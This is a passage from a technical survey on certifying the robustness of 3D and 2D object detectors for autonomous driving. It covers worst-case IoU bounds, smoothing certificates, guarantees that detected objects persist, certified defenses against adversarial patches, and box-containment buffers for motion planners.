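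One way to certify IoU is to start from intervals for the box, which bound propagation or median smoothing can supply, and find the worst box that they allow. The obvious method applies interval arithmetic to each step of the IoU formula. It computes the smallest possible shared volume $I_{\min}$ and the largest possible volume $V_{\max}$ of the predicted box, and combines them:

$$\mathrm{IoU} \ge \frac{I_{\min}}{V_{\text{ref}} + V_{\max} - I_{\min}}.$$

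This bound is valid but often far too low. Suppose the intervals let each face of the example car's box move by up to 6.25% of the car's extent in that direction, or 25 cm for the front and rear, 12.5 cm for the sides and about 9 cm for the top and bottom. The smallest box then has 67% of the car's volume and the largest has 142%, so the formula gives 0.67/(1 + 1.42 − 0.67) = 0.38. But no box can be the smallest and the largest at once, and the worst possible box is the smallest, with an IoU of 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, interval arithmetic therefore fails to certify a detector that easily satisfies the specification.

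In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) present the exact alternative, VerifIoU, for boxes in images. They describe a box by the positions of its four edges. Moving one edge toward the matching edge of the true box never lowers the IoU, wherever the other three edges are. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. The exception is when the intervals of opposite edges overlap, because the box can then shrink to nothing and the worst IoU is 0. Chiang and colleagues had used the same 16-box check in 2020.

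Cohen and colleagues tested both methods on two small networks, one that locates a handwritten digit on a black background and one that locates a runway from a landing aircraft. Each network has a few convolutional layers and outputs four coordinates, with no confidence score or suppression. On 40 images per task, they checked whether the IoU with the true box stays at or above 0.5. The table gives the share of runway images they certified when every pixel value may change independently by a small amount. The coordinate intervals come from CROWN, a bound propagation method that tracks linear relations between neurons.

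| Maximum change per pixel value | Interval arithmetic | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |

(These percentages fit 36 images rather than 40. For example, 97.2% is 35 out of 36.)

Both columns use the same network and coordinate intervals, so the whole difference comes from the last step of the calculation, which takes negligible time compared with bounding the network. For digits at 0.0004, the certified share rose from 0% to 66.6%. The exact minimum still needs tight intervals to work well. With CROWN-IBP, which bounds the network more loosely but with less computation, it certified only 8.3% of runway images at 0.0004, and with plain interval propagation it certified none.

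If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a perturbation of 0.0004 is about a tenth of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The network tolerated larger changes when all pixels became brighter or darker together. At a brightness change of 0.004, interval arithmetic certified 77.8% of runway images, and the exact minimum certified 94.4%.

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, put the overlap test inside the network instead. Most verifiers can't handle division, so they rewrite the condition $I/U > t$ as

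$$I - tU > 0,$$

where $I$ is the shared area and $U$ the area that the boxes cover together. Extra layers after the network's output compute the left side, and α,β-CROWN checks whether it can become negative. Since this tool also splits hard cases, they report that it settles many more queries than interval propagation. Their runway network shows another limit on certificates against the true box. Its mean IoU is only 0.52, so on a typical image there is little overlap to lose before it drops below 0.5.

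The networks in both studies output a single box, but real detectors choose among many candidates. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) extended verification to this choice in *IoUCert*, for images with one object. Their method bounds every candidate's confidence score and keeps each candidate that could have the highest score somewhere in the perturbation set. If one candidate's score lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, the detector could choose either, so both must overlap the true box enough. They applied the method to a runway detector with 11.3 million parameters under changes in brightness. Of 50 images that the detector handled correctly without perturbation, they proved robustness for 48 at a brightness change of 0.01, 40 at 0.1 and 9 at 0.3. Verification took an average of 29 seconds per image at 0.01 and 12 minutes at 0.1.

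These brightness limits aren't directly comparable to the much smaller 0.0004 above, because a single number describes a brightness change, whereas independent pixel noise can vary in thousands of directions. Brückner and colleagues also replaced the detector's max-pooling layers with averages to make verification easier, and left scenes with several objects for future work. Lébé and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that worst-case IoU verification still doesn't apply to large detectors and datasets.

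All these proofs also assume that the network computes in exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that rounding on real hardware can break such guarantees. They built networks with harmful behavior that every verifier they tested failed to detect.

### The exact minimum in three dimensions

Anchor-based detectors predict centers and extents, not the positions of faces. Converting the intervals for the center and length into intervals for the front and rear faces allows boxes that the original intervals rule out. For a 3D box with the same, known heading as the reference, a short derivation avoids this conversion.

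Start with the direction along the car's length, and hold everything else about the predicted box fixed. Let $A$ be the area of the cross-section that the two boxes share and $B$ the cross-section of the predicted box. If the predicted box has center $c$ and length $l$, and the reference runs from $r_1$ to $r_2$, the length they share is

$$s(c,l) = \min\!\left(c+\tfrac{l}{2},\, r_2\right) - \max\!\left(c-\tfrac{l}{2},\, r_1\right),$$

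and a negative value means that the boxes don't touch. The rearrangement that Elboher and colleagues use turns $\mathrm{IoU} \ge t$, for any positive $t$, into

$$(1+t)\,A\,s(c,l) - t\,B\,l \ge t\,V_{\text{ref}}.$$

The minimum of two linear functions is concave and the maximum is convex, so $s$ is concave and the whole left side is too. The pairs $(c,l)$ that satisfy the condition therefore form a convex set, which means that if two boxes reach the threshold, every box between them does too. A function with this property for every threshold is called quasi-concave.

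The intervals for $c$ and $l$ form a rectangle. If the IoU reaches the threshold at all four corners, it does so across the whole rectangle, so the lowest IoU occurs at a corner. The same argument applies to the width and height, each paired with its own center coordinate. Each pair in turn can therefore be moved to one of its corners without raising the IoU, which leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 boxes to check. The minimum over these boxes is exact because the intervals allow all 64 of them.

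For the example car 20 m ahead, the intervals from the previous section put the center between 19.7 and 20.4 m and the length between 3.8 and 4.2 m. We also assume that the center can be off by up to 15 cm sideways and 10 cm vertically, that the width is between 1.9 and 2.1 m, and that the height is between 1.4 and 1.6 m. The worst of the 64 boxes is the smallest one at the far end, with an IoU of 0.625. Converting the intervals to face positions first would put the rear between 17.6 and 18.5 m and the front between 21.6 and 22.5 m. These ranges allow a box only 3.1 m long, although the detector's length never drops below 3.8 m. With the same conversion for width and height, the guaranteed IoU falls to 0.496, below a threshold of 0.5.

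Brückner and colleagues avoid this loss for 2D boxes by working with center and size directly. They check 169 candidate points to find both the minimum and maximum IoU, though by the argument above, the minimum alone needs only 16. Their IoU bounds were more than 50% tighter than those from the method of Cohen and colleagues. Both methods still proved about the same number of images robust, because the verifier could make up for the looser bounds by splitting the problem into more cases, each of which took less time.

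The benefit of treating quantities jointly depends on the task. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verified networks that locate several keypoints on one object, checking all the points against a joint specification. In a test with local occlusions, this approach proved 199 of 200 images robust, compared with 95 for the baseline.

### When the heading is uncertain

The corner check fails once the heading can vary. Two copies of the example car with the same center have an IoU of 1 when their headings differ by 0° or 180°. At 90°, they share a 2 m by 2 m square, seen from above, and together cover 12 m², so the IoU is 1/3. Checking only the ends of a certified interval from 0° to 180° would therefore certify a perfect overlap.

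Checking only the endpoints can fail for narrow intervals too. For example, a predicted box might be 4.6 m long instead of 4 m and sit 0.5 m too far to one side, but be otherwise correct. With the right heading, its IoU is 0.536. Turning it by 10° in either direction raises the IoU to 0.544, because the box covers slightly more of the car at one end and loses less at the other. A check at −10° and +10° would miss the worst case in the middle and certify a minimum IoU that is slightly too high.

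There is a simple way to get a valid, though not exact, bound. It uses the Jaccard distance,

$$d_J(b_1,b_2) = 1 - \mathrm{IoU}(b_1,b_2),$$

which is a metric, as Kumar and Goldstein note. It is symmetric, is zero only for identical boxes, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from one box to another is never longer than the route through a third. If box $a$ has an IoU of 0.9 with $b$, and $b$ has 0.9 with $c$, then $a$ and $c$ must have at least 0.8.

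Now turn the predicted box around its own center until its heading matches the reference. The IoU of the turned box with the reference is at least the minimum over the 64 corners. The distance between the original and the turned box depends only on the angle and the ratio of length to width. For the longest and narrowest box in the example, 4.2 m by 1.9 m, and a heading error of 5°, this distance is about 0.10. So if the heading is certified to within 5°, the guaranteed IoU is about 0.625 − 0.10 = 0.52. This is still above 0.5, but the bound becomes useless for large angles, since a turn of 90° alone costs two thirds. (Huang and colleagues use a bound of their own for rotated boxes in their camera and LiDAR tests.)

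### Certifying the overlap directly

Center smoothing, which the previous section applied to headings, does not use intervals. With the Jaccard distance, it also works for whole boxes. In this distance, the ball of radius $R$ around a box $z$ contains every box whose IoU with $z$ is at least $1-R$. The smoothed detector outputs the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy boxes.

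As with headings, $R$ is large enough that the ball around the clean output $z$ still contains more than half of the noisy boxes after any allowed perturbation. It therefore shares some box $y$ with the smallest ball for the perturbed scan, whose center is $z'$. That smallest ball can't have a radius above $R$, because the ball around $z$ already contains enough boxes, and so

$$d_J(z,z') \le d_J(z,y) + d_J(y,z') \le R + R = 2R.$$

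Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so the practical algorithm picks the sampled box with the smallest median distance to the others. Any two boxes in the smallest ball are at most twice its radius apart, so a ball of twice that radius around any one of them covers the rest. A ball around the chosen box needs a radius no larger than this to cover as many boxes. The second $R$ in the inequality above therefore becomes $2R$, and the certified distance becomes $3R$.

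The factor of 3 makes high overlaps hard to certify. Certifying an IoU of 0.5 requires $3R \le 0.5$, so $R$ can be at most 1/6, and nearly all the noisy boxes must have an IoU of at least 0.83 with the chosen one. If the example car's box is shifted only in the forward direction, it can be off by 36 cm. If it is shifted by the same percentage of its size in all three directions, it can be off by about 12 cm along the length, 6 cm along the width and 5 cm in height. Certifying an IoU of 0.7 requires nearly all the noisy boxes to have an IoU of at least 0.9 with the chosen one.

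Median smoothing's intervals guarantee a higher IoU than center smoothing when a single coordinate varies smoothly. Suppose the noisy boxes differ only in forward position, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the perturbation is again 1.44 times as large as the noise. Median smoothing keeps the center within 0.14 m of its clean position, which gives an IoU of at least 0.93 with the clean box. For center smoothing, the ball must contain about 92.5% of the boxes, so it reaches 0.18 m in each direction, which is an IoU distance (1 − IoU) of 0.085. Tripling this distance gives a guaranteed IoU of only 0.74, before any allowance for sampling error.

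But center smoothing doesn't depend on how the noisy runs describe the same box. If 10% of the runs confuse the car's front with its back, the heading interval covers nearly the whole circle, while the Jaccard distances don't change. Center smoothing also handles runs that miss the car, because Kumar and Goldstein count the overlap with a missing box as zero. A missing box is therefore at distance 1 from any real box, so any certified distance below 1 guarantees that the box doesn't disappear.

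They tested the method on MTCNN, a face detector, with 50 random photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For each image they used 5,000 noisy runs to find the center and 10,000 more to certify it with 99% confidence. They allowed perturbations with norms from 0.1 to 0.5, twice the standard deviation of the noise. The median certified distance stayed below 0.2 throughout, which corresponds to an IoU of at least 0.8 between the clean and the perturbed box.

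This is a strong result. At this noise level, the sampling margins require the ball to contain all but about five of the 10,000 noisy boxes. Since three times its radius is below 0.2, those boxes must have an IoU above 0.93 with the center. The low noise helps, since certificates were weaker when the noise was as large as the perturbation. However, 0.2 is a median, so up to half of the photographs may have weaker guarantees. Portraits are also much easier than a street with ten cars because they usually show one large face. Finally, the reference is the smoothed detector's own box for the clean image, so a guarantee about the true box also depends on how much those two boxes overlap.

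Certifying one example in these experiments took between one and three minutes on a single graphics card. Choosing the center from 5,000 boxes means comparing about 12.5 million pairs, and for rotated 3D boxes each comparison requires computing the intersection of two rotated rectangles. Kumar and Goldstein describe a variant that compares only about 30 candidate centers with the other boxes, which reduces the number of comparisons to about 150,000 and keeps the factor of 3.

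### Errors that IoU ignores or misjudges

An overlap guarantee is of little use to a controller because it only loosely limits the distance error in meters. If the certificate guarantees an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, the predicted box may be half as long as the example car and cover only its front half. The real rear bumper is then 2 m closer than the detector reports. If the predicted box is instead twice as long as the car and extends backward, the bumper is 4 m farther away than reported. At a threshold of 0.9, these limits shrink to 0.40 and 0.44 m, but center smoothing would then need noisy boxes with an IoU of 0.97. It is better to use the overlap to judge the detector as a whole and to certify the distance to the rear face separately.

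A 180° heading error also doesn't change the IoU, so a detector can be certified at an IoU of 1 and still give the wrong direction of travel on every perturbed scan. The overlap measure can stay as it is, because any planner that needs the direction can get it from the separate vote on front and back in the previous section.

The strictness toward small objects is harder to dismiss. A vehicle that passes at a fixed distance loses the same 0.3 m of clearance whether the object is a pedestrian or a car, although one can argue that the error is larger for the pedestrian because it is half of the person's width. Lower thresholds for small classes fix part of this, but each one needs a justification. Size in the image causes a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues tested their runway detector along one landing approach under a brightness change of 0.002 and found it least stable when the aircraft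 was far away, with a worst-case IoU of 0.34 in one image. They leave open at what distance and with what threshold a detector should be stable. LiDAR boxes are in meters, so a car's box doesn't shrink with distance, but fewer points hit a distant car, which still makes the same threshold harder to meet.

Finally, IoU barely distinguishes boxes that are too large from boxes that are too small. A box 3.2 m long and a box 5 m long, both centered on the example car, each have an IoU of 0.8. The longer box covers the whole car, but the shorter one leaves 40 cm uncovered at each end, which is more dangerous for anyone driving around it. Raising the threshold makes both errors smaller but still doesn't distinguish between them.

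## Guaranteeing that a detected object stays detected

Intervals and overlap scores both measure a box, so they only help if the detector outputs one. A more basic requirement is that the detector outputs a box for the object at all, even if the box is somewhat misplaced or the wrong size.

The argument for certifying existence first is that a vehicle can allow for a misplaced box more easily than a missing one. A planner that keeps 2 m away from every box still avoids the example car when its box is 0.5 m out of place. If the box is missing, the planner has no box to keep away from. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) makes a similar argument about class labels. A self-driving car that mistakes an oncoming car for a pedestrian can still stop, but one that misses it may crash. Tracking software can bridge a frame or two in which the detector misses a car, which weakens the argument for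 brief failures. Tracking helps much less against a printed pattern on the car's rear, because the pattern stays in view.

Existence is also easier to certify than overlap. Any guaranteed IoU above zero means that some box overlaps the car, so a detector that satisfies an overlap specification also satisfies existence, but a detector that satisfies existence often doesn't satisfy the overlap specification.

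### Three versions of existence

Write each entry of the output as $(b, c, s)$, a box with its class and confidence score, and let $\tau$ be the score threshold. The reference box $b_{\text{ref}}$ has class $c_{\text{ref}}$, and $d$ is the distance between the centers of two boxes. For every $x' \in S(x)$, the list $D(x')$ must contain an entry that meets one of these conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
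\text{anywhere:} \quad & s \ge \tau \\
\text{nearby:} \quad & s \ge \tau \ \text{ and } \ d(b, b_{\text{ref}}) \le r \\
\text{nearby, same class:} \quad & s \ge \tau, \ \ d(b, b_{\text{ref}}) \le r \ \text{ and } \ c = c_{\text{ref}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The "anywhere" version is too weak. A perturbation could lower the example car's score from 0.8 to 0.2, which removes its box, and create a new box with a score of 0.6 on a wall 12 m to the right. The list would still contain a box above the threshold, so the specification would hold even though the car is no longer detected. On a street with ten cars, the detector could miss nine of them and still meet the specification.

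Requiring a nearby box fixes this, but if the radius $r$ is too large, one box can count for two objects. For example, if two cars that are 2 m wide are parked side by side with 0.5 m between them, their centers are 2.5 m apart. With $r$ = 2 m, a single box halfway between them counts for both. A radius below 1 m prevents this for cars of this width, because their centers are at least 2 m apart when they are side by side. Pedestrians need a smaller radius. "Nearby" can also mean any overlap with the reference box, but then a box of the right size can be almost 4 m too far forward and still count.

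Including the class in the specification can make it too strict, since a label that changes from car to truck is rarely a safety problem. Merging similar classes into one, such as "vehicle", avoids most of these failures. Vehicles and pedestrians are worth keeping separate because a planner predicts different motion for each.

### How often the noisy runs must find the car

Randomized smoothing can certify existence with an ordinary vote. Choose a point on the road near the center of the car's clean box, and check in each noisy run whether the detector puts a car within 1 m of it. This is a yes-or-no event, so the bound behind the percentile lemma limits how far its probability can fall. Suppose the smoothed detector reports a car when more than half of the runs find one. If $q$ is the event's probability on the clean scan, the bound stays above 1/2, and the car provably stays in the output,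 when

$$q > \Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma).$$

For $\varepsilon/\sigma$ = 1.44, the detector must find the car in more than 92.5% of noisy runs. With the same sampling margin as for the percentiles, it must find the car in about 1,900 of 2,000 runs. The required percentage is 84.1% at a ratio of 1 and 97.7% at a ratio of 2.

The deployed detector has no access to the clean box's location, so it has to check every point on a fixed grid. It reports a car at each point that has one within 1 m in more than half of the runs. The certificate then covers a grid point close to the clean box, and the detector checks that point on every scan. The detector may report the same car at several neighboring points, but a later step can group these reports.

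Chiang and colleagues instead use their coordinate intervals to guarantee that a box still exists. They fill empty slots with infinity, so the certified upper limit on a coordinate is finite only if more than 92.5% of the runs put a box in that slot. In their sample images, a red cross marks every box that a perturbation might remove or relabel.

### Certifying the score is not the same as certifying presence

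A certificate might instead bound the average confidence score over noisy runs. Each run's score is the highest score of any box within 1 m of the chosen point, or 0 if there is no such box. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the range-based bound for means applies. For the mean score to stay above a threshold of 0.3 at a ratio of 1.44, the clean mean must be above 0.82.

Either certificate can hold when the other fails. If every run finds the car with a score of 0.6, most runs are guaranteed to still find it after a perturbation, but the guaranteed mean score is only 0.12, which is below the threshold. If 85% of the runs find the car with a score of 1 and the rest miss it, the guaranteed mean score is 0.34, which is above the threshold. But 85% is less than the required 92.5%, so a perturbation might still make most runs miss the car.

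The median score avoids this conflict. Its lower limit is the 7.5th percentile of the clean scores, so if that limit is above the 0.3 threshold, the detector finds the car in at least 92.5% of the runs. The limit also shows how far the threshold could be raised. If it is 0.7, the detector would still find the car at a much higher threshold.

With bound propagation, a verifier may prove that one candidate box always scores above the detection threshold, but non-maximum suppression can still delete that box. Suppression does this only when it keeps another box that strongly overlaps the candidate, so some box always remains near the car. Chiang and colleagues set the suppression threshold at an IoU of 0.4. With that threshold, if the candidate always has an IoU of at least 0.8 with the car, the Jaccard distance (1 − IoU) from the car to the remaining box is at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so that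 box has an IoU of at least 0.2 with the car. It also has the right class if the detector runs suppression separately for each class.

### Patches that hide objects

Certified defenses against adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker prints and places in a camera's view, have mainly targeted existence. The perturbation set includes every possible change to the pixels inside a small region, anywhere in the image. A certificate for a small $\ell_2$ norm doesn't protect against these patches because their norm can be much larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every color value in a 32 by 32 patch by 0.5 gives a norm of 27.7, compared with the 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certify.

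Xiang and Mittal's system, DetectorGuard, runs an ordinary detector next to a second network that estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, so a 32 by 32 patch can corrupt at most 8 by 8 of its 48 by 48 features. The network also sets negative evidence to zero, so the worst an attacker can do is erase the evidence from the corrupted features. If the second network finds a cluster of evidence that none of the ordinary detector's boxes cover, DetectorGuard raises an alert. To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal erase the affected evidence for every patch position and check that a cluster always remains inside the object's true box.

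An object counts as detected under this guarantee if some box covers part of it, even with the wrong class, or if the system raises an alert. On camera images from KITTI, with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, the defense certified 30.6% of objects against patches far from the object, 10.9% against close patches and 2.1% against patches on the object. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images left the last figure at 2.1%, so the second network was limiting the result. Object size also matters, because 44.6% of the objects in KITTI are smaller than the patch, which can completely hide many of them.

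*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) replaces the second network with masks. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, blacks out each side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on all 120 versions. If the patch lies entirely on one side of a line, one of these versions hides it completely, and the attacker can't influence the boxes found in that version.

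The system must then remove duplicates without letting the attacker exploit this step. It deletes a box $b_m$ from a masked image if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. The attacker may control that second box and can place it mostly over the part of $b_m$ that lies outside the object. Even then, the second box covers more than this share of the true box $b_{\text{true}}$:

$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{\text{true}}|}{|b_{\text{true}}|},$$

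where $|\cdot|$ is area and $b_m \setminus b_{\text{true}}$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the true box. If $b_m$ covers exactly the left half of a car, the guaranteed share is 30%. If $b_m$ has the same area but a quarter of it lies outside the car, the share falls to 17.5%.

For the main results, Xiang and colleagues only required this share to be above zero. The table shows their certified recall, the percentage of real objects that have a guarantee, on Pascal VOC and on COCO, a harder set of photographs with 80 object classes. The patch is a square that covers 1% of the image, and both defenses use the same ordinary detector.

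| What counts as detected | VOC: far / close / on object | COCO: far / close / on object |
|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard: part of the object with any class, or an alert | 32.7 / 25.1 / 12.0 | 13.7 / 8.0 / 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker: part of the object, any class | 61.9 / 49.8 / 21.5 | 44.6 / 31.8 / 18.1 |
| ObjectSeeker: part of the object, correct class | 58.9 / 46.7 / 18.0 | 41.5 / 28.8 / 15.5 |

Requiring the correct class lowers certified recall by only about three percentage points. Requiring a good box lowers it more, since a variant that guarantees an IoU above 0.5 certified 48.3% of VOC objects against far patches, compared with 58.9% for partial coverage with the correct class. If an attacker may choose any position, the figures for patches on the object apply, because Xiang and colleagues found the same certified recall for all positions together. Against that attacker, more than 80%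 of VOC objects have no guarantee. The detector found 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects on clean images at these settings, so even a perfect defense could not be expected to reach 100%.

These results are for camera images, but the masking argument doesn't depend on pixels. One could divide a LiDAR scan with vertical planes and run a 3D detector on the points on each side. If all the points an attacker changes lie on one side of a plane, the boxes from the other side are unaffected. The camera results don't show whether detectors can recognize cars from such partial scans.

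### Detectors that report objects everywhere

Lébé and colleagues tested their detector against vanishing attacks, which remove boxes; mislabeling attacks, which change their classes; and fabrication attacks, which add boxes where there is no object. An existence certificate covers vanishing, and mislabeling if it includes the class, but not fabrication. Xiang and Mittal point out that a detector that outputs every possible box never misses an object. Such a detector is useless, yet it satisfies all three versions of existence under any perturbation.

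Partial coverage makes this even easier. A single box around the whole image covers every object of its class, so a defense could respond to a suspected attack by outputting one such box per class. Xiang and colleagues use this trick to show that, for certified recall, a defense that raises alerts is no weaker than one that always returns boxes. The result is correct, but it also shows that partial coverage guarantees little about whether a box is useful.

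They reply that false alarms are a matter of ordinary performance. A defense must run without advance knowledge of which images contain a patch, so one that always outputs huge boxes would score badly on clean images, where the usual IoU rules apply. ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on clean VOC images only from 94.3% to 92.9%. This is a good answer to the worry that a designer could cheat by using huge boxes. But accuracy on clean images doesn't measure false alarms under attack, and a patch that fails to hide a car may still produce alerts or boxes on an empty road.

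An unneeded emergency stop can cause a crash. Suppose the example car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h), another car follows 20 m behind, and the following driver needs one second to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the following car needs a gap of at least 30 m to avoid a collision. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a vehicle could return control to the driver after an alert, but a car without a driver can't do that.

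False alerts also occur without an attacker. With YOLOv4, DetectorGuard raised one on 1.7% of clean KITTI images, which would average one every six seconds for a camera that takes ten images a second. A vehicle could wait for several alerts in a row, but it would then react later to a real object. Xiang and Mittal propose a defense against deliberately added boxes, in which a second classifier checks each box and deletes those it labels as background. They describe this defense as empirical, without a proof.

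Smoothing can certify absences as well as detections. If few noisy runs report a car at a grid point, that point provably stays empty, by the same argument that keeps a real car in the output. The share of runs required to report a car sets the balance between missed cars and false detections. The table gives the limits for $\varepsilon/\sigma$ = 1.44, without allowing for sampling error.

| Share of runs needed to report a car | A real car stays if it appears in more than | An empty point stays empty if a car appears in fewer than |
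|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% of clean runs | 7.5% of clean runs |
| 20% | 72.5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 56.3% | 0.3% |

Lowering the required share to 20% makes it much easier to protect real cars, but an attack could then turn a false box that appears in 2% of clean runs into a reported car. If the required share is 10%, 2,000 runs are too few to certify an empty point, because even if no run reports a car there, the true share could be as high as 0.6% at the confidence used above.

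Certifying that a whole lane stays empty also means checking many points. At one point per square meter, a lane 4 m wide and 80 m long has 320. If each check fails with a probability of at most 0.001%, all 320 hold with at least 99.68% confidence. It makes sense to concentrate this effort on the vehicle's planned path, where a false box would trigger braking, and to accept more false boxes elsewhere in exchange for fewer missed objects.

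## Guaranteeing that the box covers the object

A detector can find a car and still leave part of it outside the box. Motion planners usually treat the space outside all boxes as free, so the uncovered part of the car is a place where the vehicle may drive. A containment specification rules this out. Let $b \oplus \beta$ be the box $b$ with every face moved outward by a buffer $\beta$. The certificate then proves

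$$b_{\text{true}} \subseteq b(x') \oplus \beta \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

The argument for this specification is that a planner must avoid everywhere the object may be, so a box that is too small is much more dangerous than one that is too large. The earlier example had two boxes centered on the car, each with an IoU of 0.8. The 5 m box marks half a meter of free road at each end as occupied. The 3.2 m box leaves 0.4 m of the car uncovered at each end, so a planner that keeps 0.3 m away from every box could steer through the last 10 cm of the bumper.

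### Why an overlap guarantee is a poor substitute

A certified IoU does imply containment if the planner enlarges the box enough. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, worked out how much is enough for upright rectangles in camera images. If the IoU is at least $t$, scaling the predicted box about its center by

$$k = \frac{2-t}{t}$$

always covers the true box, and no smaller factor does.

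The proof uses the region that the two boxes share. This region lies inside the true box and fills at least a fraction $t$ of it, so the true box is at most $1/t$ times as long as the region in any direction. In the worst case, the two are flush at one end, and the region's half-length $s/2$ has to grow by the full missing length, $s/t - s$, which means scaling it by a factor of $2/t - 1$. The predicted box contains the shared region, so scaling the predicted box by the same factor also covers the true box. The same steps work for 3D boxes with matching headings.

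At an IoU of 0.8 the factor is 1.5, and at 0.7 it is 1.86, which enlarges a 4 m by 2 m box to 7.4 m by 3.7 m. Most detections need far less. Schuster and colleagues ran YOLOv5, an image detector, on simulated driving scenes and measured how much wider each box had to be to cover the car. Among boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, the average factor was 1.075 and the largest was 2.26, compared with a proven worst case of 3.

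A planner that already keeps a fixed distance can use a slightly smaller factor. With a buffer of 0.5 m on each side and the largest car that German law allows, which measures 7.43 m along its diagonal, the factor at an IoU of 0.5 falls from 3 to 2.87. Starting from limits on the individual box parameters requires less enlargement.

### A tolerance inside a critical area

*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) does this for PIXOR, a LiDAR detector that works on a view from above. PIXOR divides the ground into 0.4 m by 0.4 m cells. For each cell, it outputs a confidence score, the cosine and sine of the heading, the offset from the cell to the car's center in two directions, and the logarithms of the car's width and length.

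In a critical area near the vehicle, where a missed car or a badly placed box could lead directly to a collision, the detector must find every car and place its box within a fixed tolerance. Ordinary accuracy is enough elsewhere. In the experiments, the critical area reaches 30 m ahead and 15 m to each side. A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 30 m from about 66 km/h, so motorway speeds would need a longer area. Cheng leaves the exact shape to the designer, who should consider the brakes and the planner. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead derives its zones from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for safe distances in traffic.

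Standard training can't show that a detector meets such a requirement, because the loss (the error that training minimizes) reaches zero only when the prediction equals the label exactly. Cheng replaces it with the distance to an interval,

$$\mathrm{dist}(v, [a,b]) = \max(a - v,\; v - b,\; 0),$$

which is zero everywhere inside the interval. (The definition printed in the paper measures the distance to the nearer end and isn't zero in the middle. The accompanying code uses the version above.) For a cell that holds the center of a labeled car, the loss is

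$$\mathrm{dist}(o_1, [\tau, \infty)) + \sum_{k=2}^{7} \mathrm{dist}(o_k, [y_k - \delta_k,\; y_k + \delta_k]),$$

where $o_k$ are the cell's seven outputs, $y_k$ the labels, $\tau$ the score threshold and $\delta_k$ the tolerances. A loss of zero therefore means that the score reaches the threshold and every other output is within its tolerance.

Cheng uses bound propagation to account for perturbations, but only in the last few layers of the detector, PIXOR. PIXOR's backbone computes features from the scan, and its header turns them into boxes. Cheng freezes the backbone and retrains a copy of the header for the critical area. During training, every feature that enters the chosen layers may change by up to $\xi$, and the header computes intervals for its outputs instead of single values. The robust loss is zero only if the lowest possible score still reaches the threshold and both ends of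 every other interval are within tolerance. When the loss is zero, any scan whose features differ from those of the training scan by at most $\xi$ gives a box within tolerance.

### From tolerance to buffer

Cheng's first lemma converts the tolerances into the distance in meters that a planner needs. If a detector reports the example car as 3.8 m long, which is 0.2 m too short, and places its center 0.3 m too far back, the true front face is 0.4 m ahead of the reported one. The center error contributes 0.3 m and half the length error contributes 0.1 m. A heading error of 5° moves a front corner sideways by 2 m × sin 5°, about 0.17 m, and forward by 0.08 m. The box therefore needs a buffer of 0.48 m at the front.

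In general, let $d$ be the largest possible error of the center, $\kappa$ the largest heading error, $l$ the predicted length, and $L$ and $W$ the largest length and width that the tolerance allows for the true car. A car turned by $\alpha$ relative to its box takes up $L\cos\alpha + W\sin\alpha$ along the length of that box, so the buffer at the front and rear must exceed

$$d + \max_{|\alpha| \le \kappa} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L\cos\alpha + W\sin\alpha - l\right).$$

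The formula for the sides swaps length and width. If the center may be off by 0.3 m in any direction, the sides of the example box need 0.47 m, and the enlarged box measures 4.76 m by 2.94 m. (These amounts apply to each face. The wording of the lemma could also mean adding them once to the total length, which would give each end only half of what it needs.)

The tolerances in Cheng's experiment were much tighter, at 0.01 for every output. By the same formula, a box of 4 m by 2 m needs to be extended by only about 8 cm at the front and rear and 7 cm at the sides. Most of this comes from the tolerance on the car's size, because 0.01 on a base-10 logarithm allows an error of 2.3%, or 9 cm in length.

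### Keeping the overlapping candidates

The guarantee so far applies to the box from one cell. Neighboring cells propose boxes for the same car, and if one of those boxes scores higher, non-maximum suppression deletes the box that provably covers the car and keeps one that may not cover it.

Cheng replaces suppression in the critical area with non-max-inclusion. The algorithm takes the highest-scoring box, collects every remaining box that overlaps it strongly, and outputs one box that encloses them all. It then repeats this with the boxes that are left. The enlarged box from the guaranteed cell is always inside some output box, so that output box also covers the labeled car.

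On KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, one box had to contain up to 20 candidates and could be 60% wider and 30% longer than the highest-scoring box. For the example car, the enlarged box would measure 5.2 m by 3.2 m. Some of this enlargement may come from the prototype rather than the method itself. The prototype repeatedly stretches the width by 10% and the length by 5% until all the candidates fit, so both figures correspond to five steps, and a box that only needs more length also gets wider. Cheng calls this implementation non-optimal. The smallest enclosing box would be easy to compute and never larger.

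### What the proof covers

The two lemmas and the inclusion step prove that the final list has a box around the labeled car, but only for training scans, and only once the robust loss on them is zero. A new scan has no label, so nobody can check the loss on it. Cheng treats the proof as one part of a safety argument that also needs careful data collection and testing.

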